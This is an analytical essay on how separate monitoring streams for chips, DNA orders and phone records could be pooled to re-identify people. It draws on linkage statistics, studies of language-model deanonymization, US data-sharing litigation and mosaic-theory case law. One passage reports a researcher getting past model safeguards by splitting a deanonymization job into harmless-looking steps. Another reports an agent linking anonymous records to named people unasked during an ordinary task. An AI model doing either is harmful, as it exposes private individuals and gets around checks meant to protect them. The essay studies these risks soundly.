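The analyst then sets two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one count as links, pairs below the lower one count as non-links, and a clerk reviews whatever falls between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given error rates, their rule leaves the fewest pairs for the clerk. In practice the choice of thresholds is subjective, according to *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024), and the original method often links several records to the same one because it judges each pair separately.

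Governments already link records routinely. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes software that compares people's records across prisons, probation and the courts, and gives every pair that scores above a threshold a single new identifier. The Ministry of Justice (2026) has also explained how it keeps such linkage running every week. An official who searches by the new identifier may see a single person's history, with no sign that the link was only 97% certain.

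### Matching on behavior

When records have no name, address or phone number to compare, an analyst can compare what people did. In the classic case, Netflix released film ratings without customers' names in 2006, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of the ratings to public reviews on the film site IMDb. They gave more weight to obscure films than to popular ones, allowed the dates to differ somewhat, and accepted the best match only if it scored well above the second-best.

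The same approach works on other habits. *Expanding the attack surface* tested it on location records and grocery shopping, and found that accuracy fell only slowly as the number of people grew. For the three monitoring streams, the obvious habit to compare is timing. If a cloud account is busy only on days when a certain laboratory receives DNA, each match is weak evidence of a connection, but the evidence accumulates over a year. Writing style can also be compared if the streams include text, such as emails to a DNA supplier.

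### Identification in bits

Privacy researchers often measure how close an observer is to identifying someone in bits. One bit of information halves the number of candidates. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, and

$$\log_2 260{,}000{,}000 \approx 28$$

so 28 halvings leave one person. A fact that is true of $n$ people in a population of $N$ is worth $\log_2(N/n)$ bits.

Knowing that someone lives in a postcode area with 10,000 adults gives 14.7 bits of information. Their date of birth adds another 14.4, since about one adult in 22,000 has any particular date of birth, and their sex adds 1. The total is 30 bits, slightly more than the 28 needed to single out one adult. Attributes like these, which help to single out a person without naming them, are called quasi-identifiers. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that the combination of postcode, date of birth and sex was unique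 for 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle recalculated the figure in 2006 and got 63%.

A target's anonymity set is everyone who fits all that an observer knows about the target. With 28 bits of information or more, the set may contain only the target, while 20 bits would leave about 250 people. Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci (2025), in *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off*, suggest that almost any variable could act as a quasi-identifier in the right context. Boyd, Sastry and colleagues (2026), in *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing*, make the related point that no attribute has a fixed level of risk. The risk depends on what else the observer knows and how common the combination of attributes is, so an observer needs fewer additional facts to single out a member of a small group.

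Bits add up only when the facts are independent, and the facts in monitoring streams often aren't.

### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented except the adult population. Suppose that 40,000 people appear in the chip register and 20,000 in the DNA orders. If buying chips had nothing to do with buying DNA, the expected number of people in both would be

$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 20{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000} \approx 3$$

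This calculation underestimates the overlap between the two lists because the same research institutes buy both products. If 5% of DNA customers also buy chips, 1,000 people are in both lists. Appearing in the chip register provides 12.7 bits of information about a random adult, but only 4.3 bits about somebody already known to buy DNA. An official who relied on the calculation might wrongly conclude that joining the lists would expose almost nobody, or that anybody found in both must be doing something extraordinary.

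Adding phone records would narrow the group further. If 2% of the 1,000 people called the same number on the evenings when their processors and their DNA arrived, 20 people would remain. Singling out one of them takes another 4.3 bits of information, which a home postcode would usually supply.

The chip register has a serial number, a building and a date for each of the 20 chips. The DNA company has a name, a sequence and a date, and the phone company has numbers and times. An analyst can infer four things from the joined record that no single stream contains: that a named person has both the computing power to run a biological AI model and the material to test its designs, that the two purchases probably belong to one project, that somebody else was waiting for the deliveries, and roughly when the laboratory work began.

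Some of the inferences will be wrong. The 20 could easily include a purchasing manager who calls the same courier whenever something arrives, and two people who call their spouses every evening.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed 5% overlap, which nobody has measured. An overlap of 1% would leave 4 people on the final list, and 20% would leave 80. Linkage errors matter just as much. If the software wrongly links one in a million of the 800 million pairs, it creates about 800 false matches alongside the 1,000 true ones. If the call pattern is equally common among the false matches, the final list has 36 entries, 16 of which combine one person's processor records with another person's virus records.

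### What phone records have revealed

*Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of how little location data it takes to single someone out. The researchers had 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, showing which mast each phone had used and in which hour. They picked a few random points from one person's record, such as being near a particular mast between nine and ten on a particular Tuesday, and counted how many people's records contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people.

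Later work mostly supports the result. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* used three months of records and found that three points singled out 98% of people in a set of 100,000 and 93% in a set of a million. Two points singled out 69% of people in the larger set. But *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out only about 75% of people in Shenzhen, and that adding more points barely raised the share. Many people there used their phones too rarely to produce many location records.

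To put a name to a unique record, an observer has to learn the four places and times from somewhere else, and a second and third stream would help with this. If Weber signed for her processors in March and her DNA in April, the delivery records supply two of the four points. These are less useful than random points because her colleagues' phones were using the same mast, but her phone's movements on other evenings would separate her from most of them.

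Phone records can be revealing even without locations. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell tested this in *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), with 823 volunteers who installed an app that logged about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, but not their content. The researchers looked up the numbers in public directories and drew conclusions from who had called whom. One volunteer had talked to a cardiology group and called a hotline for a heart-monitoring device, and another had made frequent calls to a dealer in semiautomatic rifles. The researchers confirmed from public sources that the first had an irregular heartbeat and the second owned such a rifle. These inferences depended largely on the directories, because a list of phone numbers reveals little about someone's health unless it is joined to a list of which numbers belong to cardiologists.

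### How results change with the size of the crowd

Most identification experiments involve far fewer people than live in a country. Identification succeeds less often as the number of people grows, because more of them resemble the target. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) set out to predict how fast the success rate falls.

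They measure success by the fraction of people whom a technique identifies correctly. In the simplest case, where the observer can only guess among the members of an anonymity set, that fraction is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|S_i|}$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $|S_i|$ is the size of person $i$'s anonymity set. If four people look identical in the data, each contributes a quarter.

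Their model has two parameters: entropy, which is the average number of bits that the data supplies, and the tail, which is roughly how unevenly people are spread between large anonymity sets and tiny ones. Depending on the tail, data with 40 bits of entropy could identify either 99% or 45% of the world's population. By the usual rule of thumb, 33 bits are enough to identify everyone on Earth, but that rule assumes that all combinations of attributes are equally common, as does the figure of 28 bits for American adults. The rule is a fair guide to the minimum information needed, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many people a real dataset exposes.

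Rocher and colleagues fitted the model to 476 curves from earlier datasets and experiments. When they used a tenth of the population to predict the result for all of it, the typical error was 5 percentage points for exact matching and 10 for machine-learning methods. By their model, a technique that identifies 99% of people in a crowd of 100 and 80% in a crowd of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a crowd of 10,000. The model predicts that one face-recognition system would correctly identify 62% of people from a single photograph among everyone on Earth, whereas matching by writing style or by patterns of contact gets much worse beyond 100 to 1,000 people.

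Writing style is a weak way to identify someone in a whole country, but it can become useful once joined records have reduced the number of candidates. In the invented example, the chip and DNA lists reduce 260 million adults to 1,000, and writing style and contact patterns still work fairly well in a group of that size.

### What language models change

Until recently, joining records without a shared key required an expert to build a method for the particular data, or an investigator to work for many hours. Language models can now read free text, search the web, and judge whether two descriptions fit the same person. Several studies in 2026 measured how well they do this, and many used the same set of 1,250 partly redacted interviews about AI at work, which Anthropic published in December 2025.

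Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, focused on the 125 interviews with scientists. A model found 24 that mentioned published work, and a second model with web search looked for the publications. Li confirmed 6 of its matches by hand. Some were dissertations, which identify the scientist because they have only one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the choice. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li got past the models' safeguards by dividing the job into steps that each looked harmless. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

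*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether an AI agent could identify people from their forum posts. The researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that the agent's answers could be checked. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent a summary of what each person had posted. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and nearly always declined to guess in the remaining cases. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

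In a larger test, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Their system used a model to extract facts from the posts, searched for the most similar profiles, used a stronger model to compare the best candidates, and kept only matches above a chosen confidence threshold. When the threshold was set so that 99% of the reported matches were right, the system found 45% of the accounts, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Adding more candidates also reduced the system's success less than it does when matching by writing style. With the threshold lowered so that 90% of reported matches were right, the system found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000.

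These people had chosen to connect their accounts, so they were probably less careful than someone who wants to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that a smaller share of people would be found outside the test. They argue that the rate of false guesses should change less. But a rate measured on people who all have a match can be too low for a population in which most people don't. Their separate test of this problem on Reddit accounts was still fairly encouraging for an attacker.

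In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran the Netflix experiment with general-purpose agents. They gave each agent a noisy fragment of one customer's ratings and asked it to find that customer among 1,000. With only two films, GPT-5 found the right customer 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for Narayanan and Shmatikov's original method. With eight films, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time. The agents' advantage is mostly convenience, because they needed a plain description of the task, while Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design an algorithm.

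In a further test that matters more for keeping streams apart, Ko and colleagues gave agents two datasets and an ordinary analytical task, without asking them to identify anybody. Claude 4.5 still connected the anonymous record to the named person in 16 of 20 cases. An AI system that screens DNA orders and can search the web might similarly work out who is behind an order, and what else they are doing, while checking whether the customer is legitimate. A rule against pooling with the other streams would not prevent this, because the system would be joining its own stream to public information.

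Wen and Li (2026) ran the most controlled test so far in *AgentDoxx*. They built 822 artificial interviews around real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, so they knew the correct identity behind each one. The five best setups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models could identify 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. On 143 interviews chosen because at least one model had succeeded on them, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the people with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest setting.

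Ordinary redaction did not help much. After software masked the names of people, places and organizations in the 143 interviews, at least one model still succeeded on 85% of them, because the remaining details, such as a job description combined with a project and a span of years, were identifying. Instructing the models to protect privacy cut average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results, so anyone with access to the search log could read it.

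Language models can join records from the three monitoring streams without a neat shared field. A supplier's emails about why a customer wants a DNA sequence can be enough to find her papers, which may name the computing cluster she uses. The low price also makes more people worth investigating. At $1 to $4 each, investigating all 20,000 DNA customers in the invented example would cost $20,000 to $80,000, which a small agency could easily afford.

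### Wrong matches, old data and the case that the risk is overstated

Wen and Li looked at cases where the right name had appeared in the search results but the model chose a different answer. In 82% of them, the model named a specific wrong person. Keeping only the answers that the models marked as highly confident raised the share of correct ones to between 89% and 97% for the six strongest setups. At those rates, a program that reported 1,000 highly confident names would still include 30 to 110 people who have nothing to do with the records.

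Old data causes another kind of error. People move, change their surnames and give up phone numbers, which carriers then assign to someone else. Fellegi and Sunter's formulas include a separate term for names that differ between two files although both were correct when recorded. Long retention periods make this worse for monitoring, since a DNA supplier must keep an order for eight years, by which time the phone number on it may belong to someone else. Time can also make a record easier to link to a person. As Li notes, an interview about unpublished research may become identifiable once the paper comes out.

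Some researchers think people exaggerate the danger of re-identification. Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 published attacks in 2011 and found an average success rate of about 26%, but most of the studies were small and used data that had not been de-identified to a recognized standard. In the one attack on health data that met such a standard, the success rate was 0.013%. Daniel Barth-Jones reexamined Sweeney's most famous demonstration, in which she found the hospital record of the governor of Massachusetts by matching hospital data to a voter list. He pointed out that the list omitted a large share of the city's residents, so a unique match did not prove that nobody else in the city fit the record. More recently, *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* found only 2 potentially identifiable people among 3,662 participants in brain-imaging studies, though it still describes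 the risk as real.

The 2026 experiments partly support the critics. Wen and Li could verify matches for only 43 of Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, or 3.4%, and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) linked 53 of them each to one person or a small group. The much higher rates come from people with a large public presence. Lermen and colleagues mention earlier work in which the best models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions.

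But the critics mostly describe an outsider with a carefully prepared public dataset and an incomplete list of names. A government that pooled the three streams would be in a much stronger position, because its customer files would already contain names, its lists would be close to complete, and it could check a guess with a subpoena. The people in the files would also be easier to find than the average person, because many of them are scientists who publish their work. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified 9 of the 33 scientists in Anthropic's interviews who had discussed their past research, as far as the researchers could tell by checking the matches by hand.

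## How data collected under separate mandates comes to be pooled

An analyst can join Weber's records only if somebody has made the chip, DNA and communications streams searchable together. Separate mandates often don't prevent this, because a mandate usually governs which records an agency may collect, from whom and on what grounds. Combining records that agencies already hold requires no new collection, so officials don't have to ask a legislature for a new power or a judge for a new order, and the people in the records get no new request that might alert them.

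The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of mandates. From $k$ streams, an analyst can form

$$2^k - k - 1$$

combinations of two or more, which is 4 for three streams and 1,013 for ten. A legislature that approves ten systems one at a time holds ten debates and none about the 1,013 combinations.

The documented cases of pooling involve other kinds of data. Many come from the United States in 2025 and 2026, when the Trump administration connected databases that earlier administrations had kept separate.

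### The Privacy Act and its exceptions

US law limits how federal agencies pool records about people. In the 1960s, officials proposed a national data center to combine different agencies' records on individuals, probably filed by Social Security number. A public outcry ended the plan, and Congress later passed the Privacy Act of 1974. It bars a federal agency from disclosing a record about a person, even to another agency, without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies.

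The Privacy Act's limits on disclosure have thirteen exceptions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* (2025) explains the two that matter most for pooling. The first lets employees of the agency that holds a record see it if they need it for their duties. The second lets an agency disclose a record for a "routine use", meaning a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which [the record] was collected". The agency must describe each routine use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and give the public 30 days to comment before a new one begins.

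Congress added rules for computer matching in 1988. Before a federal agency shares records with another agency or a state for an automated comparison, the two must sign an agreement that states the purpose and the legal authority. Officials must also check a match independently before cutting anyone's benefits because of it. The rules mainly cover benefit programs and federal payrolls, and they exempt matches for foreign counterintelligence. Congress also specified that nothing in the 1988 law authorizes a national data bank that merges or links agencies' records on individuals. This is weaker than a ban because an agency can claim authority under another law.

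The Privacy Act is hard to enforce. Someone whose records an agency unlawfully disclosed can win damages only by showing that the agency acted intentionally or willfully, and the act doesn't let a court order the agency to stop. Challengers therefore usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on how agencies make decisions, though the government disputes that they can. The Privacy Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents. *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) calls for wider coverage and independent oversight.

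### A sharing exception read broadly

The fullest recent test of the routine-use exception concerns SAVE, a service that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs to check people's immigration status and citizenship. Until 2025, state officials could check only one voter at a time, and they needed a DHS-issued number, which natural-born citizens don't have. In May 2025, DHS connected SAVE to the Social Security Administration's master file, which includes names, birth dates, birthplaces and citizenship. States could now upload spreadsheets of voters. If a DHS number is available and the master file doesn't confirm that the person is a living citizen, SAVE automatically checks 16 more federal systems.

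Solicitor General D. John Sauer makes the government's case in an application to the Supreme Court in *U.S. Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (Sauer, 2026). He argues that Congress has told DHS to answer states' questions about citizenship, that states have a duty to keep accurate voter rolls, and that the old system served both purposes badly. Five states had sued over its limits. The new system handled more than a million requests a day.

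The Privacy Act dispute is about why the government collects Social Security data. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled in June 2026 that the purpose was to run benefits and verify permission to work, so checking voters was not a compatible use. Sauer replies that a core purpose of a Social Security number is to identify a particular person, and that SAVE uses it that way. On this reading, almost any linkage by Social Security number would seem to pass the compatible-use test, because joining two files by the number means using it to identify people.

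He also argues that sharing Social Security data within the government causes no injury that courts can recognize, and that states learn only a person's citizenship status and whether the person has died. He comes close to denying that the mosaic effect matters when the government is the observer.

The timing of the public notices is also in dispute. DHS launched the new SAVE on May 22, 2025, but did not publish its notice until October 31. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Judge Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that giving notice afterward defeats the purpose of a law that requires it beforehand. The government responds that the late notices cured the problem for the future. If that is right, an agency can pool records first and announce it months later at little legal risk.

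The combined data also contained errors. Social Security's citizenship data had been good enough for that agency's purposes, but DHS's own analysts had warned that gaps in it could produce false results, partly because immigrants who become citizens don't have to tell the agency. Officials in Travis County, Texas, investigated 97 voters whom SAVE had flagged as apparent noncitizens and found that at least 10%, and probably up to 21%, were citizens, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026).

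Sooknanan struck down the new system. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit then ruled 2–1 against the government. The majority relied on a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act and did not decide the Privacy Act questions. On September 25, 2026, the Supreme Court let states use the system while the appeal continues, with three justices dissenting. By then, states had run at least 67 million registrations through it.

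### An order to remove information silos

President Trump made pooling a general policy in Executive Order 14243, signed on March 20, 2025. Its stated aim was to stop waste, fraud and abuse by "eliminating information silos". According to Privacy Security Academy (2026), the order promotes sharing and consolidating unclassified records within and between agencies. An earlier order had created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team meant to modernize federal software, and required agencies to give it access to their systems. Within weeks, DOGE staff had obtained or sought access to federal payment, personnel, tax and Social Security databases.

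Some evidence supports the argument from fraud. When Congress temporarily gave the Treasury access to Social Security's full list of deaths, the Treasury prevented or recovered $31 million in payments to dead people in five months. But this required only one list, used to check whether a payee was dead. DOGE had far wider access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) cites a report that by April 2025 the team could reach hundreds of pieces of personal information about people in the United States, including financial, tax and health details.

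Unions and privacy groups sued, and several district judges blocked the access. The Supreme Court lifted one of these orders, which covered Social Security data. The Fourth Circuit then threw out another in August 2025, saying it would be difficult to show that DOGE staff had no need for the records when their responsibilities were so "broad and open-ended". That reasoning shows a weakness in a rule that limits access by need, because anyone with a vague enough assignment can say they need everything. The administration has since "largely abandoned use of DOGE", according to Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* (2026), but the order on silos did not depend on DOGE.

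*Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, by two EFF lawyers (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026), describes DOGE as the first of three waves of consolidation, followed by data sharing with immigration enforcement and attempts to purge voter rolls. It argues that consolidation leads to mistakes and abuse, and that people who fear it may withdraw from public life. EPIC's *Federal Judge Shuts Down Trump-Vance Voter Purge Database* (2026) adds the security objection that pooled data gives a thief a single target.

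The government did worse in court when it shared tax records. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which asked for data on about 1.28 million people, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026). In February 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel refused to block the agreement, reasoning that the tax code gives no special protection to addresses alone. But in a separate case, a district judge found that the IRS had broken the law approximately 42,695 times by disclosing addresses without confirming that ICE had supplied the taxpayer's address in its request, according to The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*.

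Requiring ICE to provide an address in order to get one makes sense as a check on linkage, since a name alone may match many taxpayers. On September 8, another D.C. Circuit panel unanimously upheld the district judge's order. Public Citizen, which brought the earlier case, notes that the IRS procedure also let ICE omit the name of the responsible investigator and the reason the information was relevant. *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a further appeal, over a Massachusetts order that stopped ICE from using the data, was pending in August.

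The Justice Department demanded complete voter rolls from the states. It planned to check them against immigration databases and press states to remove voters it considered ineligible. It sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for refusing, according to CREW's *The Trump admin wants to put your private data in one place* (2026). CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the policy in October 2026. The ruling also stops the department from using rolls that states had already handed over for the program, according to Rivas (2026) in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ’s nationwide voter roll crusade*.

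Across these cases, conditions that could be checked constrained officials better than general standards did. A judge can count the requests that lacked an address, but would find it much harder to decide whether a purpose is "compatible" or how much a person with a broad job needs to see.

### Purchases, emergencies, contractors and tips

An agency can also buy data. Phone apps collect their users' locations, often for advertising, and some of the data ends up with brokers who sell it to anyone. In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data from around the world. The agency moved the records of phones in the United States to a separate database, and its analysts had received permission five times in two and a half years to search them. It did not believe it needed a warrant. The Privacy Act restricts what agencies disclose, so it doesn't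 stop a broker from selling data to an agency. Unbreaking (2026) reported in April that ICE was using brokers' data alongside data from the airport security agency.

Emergencies can turn temporary access to data into standing access. A passenger's attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 prompted new guidelines for the National Counterterrorism Center, which analyzes terrorism intelligence from across the government. The attorney general approved them in March 2012 as ordinary operating rules. The old rules had given the center 180 days to discard information about Americans that had no apparent link to terrorism. The new ones let it copy other agencies' entire databases and keep such information for up to five years.

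When agencies share a contractor, their data becomes easier to pool, even if no one has pooled it yet. Palantir, an American company, sells software for combining databases. In April 2025, ICE hired it for about $30 million to build a system for tracking immigrants, and other federal agencies, including the health department, also use its products. Palantir says that it doesn't merge its customers' data and that each customer controls its own. Even if that is true, there is still a risk, because once two agencies keep their records in compatible formats on the same software, joining them may take little more than a change of permissions, where it once took a year of engineering.

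Tips, the limited alerts that one system passes to another, can accumulate into a database. American banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau. A bank describes what looked odd and keeps the supporting records in case an investigator asks for them. Banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023, and FinCEN keeps them where investigators from many agencies can search them. Each report may be justified by itself, but investigators who search the whole collection can identify customers that several banks have found suspicious, which no single bank could do.

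### Pooling in public

The routes above are all indirect. Governments have also announced that they intended to pool data, with very different results.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness in 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser. Its researchers reasoned that terrorists preparing an attack must travel, rent rooms, buy materials and talk to each other, and that software might recognize this pattern across many databases. The program was therefore designed to produce the mosaic effect. Newspaper columnists and members of both parties objected, and Congress ended the program's funding in September 2003.

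The victory was partial, since Congress could stop a named program with its own budget more easily than it could stop the underlying method. A classified section of the same law let some of the tools continue for use in foreign intelligence, and journalists later found that several had moved to a research office at the NSA under new names. The program's research on privacy safeguards had apparently not moved with them.

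In China, pooling is declared policy. National plans direct officials to connect separate databases, and police forces have built platforms that do so. The best-documented is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app for the platform in 2019 and found that the platform drew on checkpoints, cameras, home visits and records of electricity use, and that it flagged lawful behavior such as avoiding neighbors or often leaving by the back door. According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 people as suspicious in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training" and jailed 706.

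Chinese officials describe this as counterterrorism. The police in Xinjiang had few legal barriers to get around, so the case is a poor guide to how pooling begins in a country with independent courts. It is better evidence of what can follow when a weak statistical signal leads directly to detention.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The AI company Anthropic raised the collection gap in a contract dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. The company allowed national security work with its model Claude but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department in January to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and the company refused the day before.

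Anthropic argued that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can automatically combine those records into a picture of each person's life across a whole population. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that the law already barred it.

The two positions are less opposed than they sound. The law bars a good deal of domestic surveillance, but mostly by restricting collection, so a term that permits every lawful use also lets an agency combine data it has lawfully bought or received. Until recently, the cost of analysts' time limited how much data anyone could combine. The Pentagon also has a reasonable point that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide which lawful missions the military carries out. A supplier's refusal is also a fragile protection, because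 the customer can go to another supplier.

In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Judge Henderson dissented because she read the law as not covering a supplier that is open about the limits it enforces. Judge Rita Lin had ruled against the government in a parallel case in August, and her decision was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The appeals court ruled on whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, so it didn't settle whether the surveillance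 Anthropic feared would be lawful.

### How far these routes would reach the three monitors

An emergency would probably join the three streams fastest. If investigators suspected that somebody had engineered a virus, they would want every order for related DNA, every cloud account that had run biological models, and the calls among the buyers. DNA suppliers already keep their records partly for this kind of inquiry, and few people would object. Deleting the joined database a year later would be harder, because some official would have to take responsibility for the decision.

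The routine-use exception would also not need as loose a reading as it did for SAVE. In that case, Sooknanan could contrast Social Security benefits with voting. If Congress set up all three monitors to prevent catastrophic misuse of technology, their purposes would be compatible, and purpose limitation would do almost nothing to keep their data separate. Drafters who wanted separation would have to define each purpose much more narrowly, for example as checking whether an exported chip is in a permitted country.

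The Privacy Act would cover few of the people involved. Chip records are mostly about companies, and DNA suppliers and phone companies aren't federal agencies. The act also wouldn't protect a scientist at a foreign institute unless she were an American citizen or permanent resident.

Tips are the route that already exists in part, because flagged DNA orders go to the FBI, which can also search Section 702 data. They could accumulate quickly. Suppose that screening wrongly flags 2% of orders, that suppliers report every flag, and that a laboratory places 100 orders a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one report in a year is

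$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

so most busy laboratories would soon be in the file. In practice, suppliers resolve many flags themselves, and false alarms cluster in laboratories that study harmless relatives of dangerous organisms. The file would therefore be smaller than this suggests, but it would repeatedly name the same innocent virologists.

The remaining routes to pooling look weaker. The order on silos covers unclassified records that agencies hold, but private companies hold most DNA orders and phone logs, and much intelligence data is classified. Brokers sell phone locations, but a DNA supplier that sold its customers' sequences would soon lose those customers. A cloud company could easily host two or three of the monitors. Encryption like SecureDNA's would keep the company from reading the sequences, though not necessarily the customers' names.

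The American cases also had two conditions that the monitoring systems lack. Nearly every American has a Social Security number, which makes federal files easy to join, but chip registers and DNA orders share no comparable identifier. There was also strong political demand for data on immigrants and voters, and it is hard to imagine a similar campaign about people who buy both processors and virus fragments.

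But a small group has fewer defenders. The voting cases reached court because states canceled people's registrations, agencies eventually published notices, and large membership organizations could show that some of their members had been harmed. If an analyst singled out a scientist from a combined file of chip and DNA records, she might notice only that her next order was taking longer than usual.

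## How courts treat data that becomes revealing only in combination

If the scientist did find out why her order was slow, and sued, she would have to persuade a judge that combining her records was unlawful even though officials obtained each one lawfully. They had an export filing, a DNA supplier's report and a list of phone numbers, and they may not have needed a warrant for any of them. They did not enter her home or listen to her calls.

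In the United States the argument turns on the Fourth Amendment, which applies only if the government has carried out a "search" or a seizure. Since 1967, the word "search" has covered intrusions on any expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, and a search usually requires a warrant. Orin Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, calls the traditional method "sequential", because a judge takes each step of an investigation alone and asks whether that step was a search. Let $S(R)$ be 1 if obtaining the records $R$ is a search and 0 if it isn't. The traditional rule is then

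$$S(A \cup B \cup C) = \max\{S(A),\, S(B),\, S(C)\}$$

so three zeros always give zero. This is the legal version of the assumption that narrow mandates add up to narrow surveillance. Under the mosaic theory, the left side can be 1 even when everything on the right is 0.

### A car, then a phone

The mosaic theory entered Fourth Amendment law through a cocaine case against Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner. Investigators put a GPS tracker on the car he drove. They had a warrant but installed the device a day after the warrant's deadline and outside the area it covered. For 28 days the tracker transmitted the car's position every seven seconds whenever it moved, producing more than 2,000 pages of data. The government relied on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which the Supreme Court had allowed police to use a radio beeper to follow a car on public roads because anyone could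 have watched it drive past.

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that tracking Jones's movements for a month was a search. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that a stranger might see one of Jones's trips, but that the chance of a stranger seeing all of them was "essentially nil", so Jones had never exposed the whole month to the public. The trips also revealed more together than separately. An observer learns little from a visit to a gynecologist, he wrote, but learns more if a visit to a baby supply store follows a few weeks later. He cited a 1989 Supreme Court ruling that let the FBI refuse requests for people's criminal records. Each conviction was already public in some courthouse, but the Court saw a "vast difference" between scattered files and a computerized summary. That ruling concerned disclosure to the public, so it doesn't settle what the government may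 compile for itself.

The Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices agreed that there had been a search, but the majority relied on the physical attachment of the tracker to the car and didn't address the mosaic theory. Five justices endorsed some form of the theory in two separate opinions. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, argued that people don't expect the police to log every movement of a car for weeks. He thought 28 days was "surely" too long and a short period would be fine, but he declined to say where the line fell. He also suggested that the answer might differ for an "extraordinary" offense. An attack with an engineered virus would presumably qualify, so his exception might cover a catastrophe monitor. Justice Sotomayor asked instead whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements so that it can learn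 their politics, religion and sexual habits "more or less at will".

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this reasoning from cars to phones. Police investigating a string of store robberies used a court order, which required less evidence than a warrant, to obtain records of which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It did not decide whether the same was true for a shorter period.

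The government mainly argued that the records belonged to the phone company. Under the third-party doctrine, someone who gives information to a business takes the risk that the business will pass it on. The doctrine comes from *United States v. Miller* (1976), about bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about the numbers a person dials. The Court declined to apply it to phone locations, which it considered far more revealing and which people hardly choose to share. The government also argued that mast records were too imprecise to reveal much. The Court came about as close as it ever has to acknowledging linkage when Chief Justice Roberts answered that investigators could use the records, "in combination with other information", to deduce a detailed log of Carpenter's movements.

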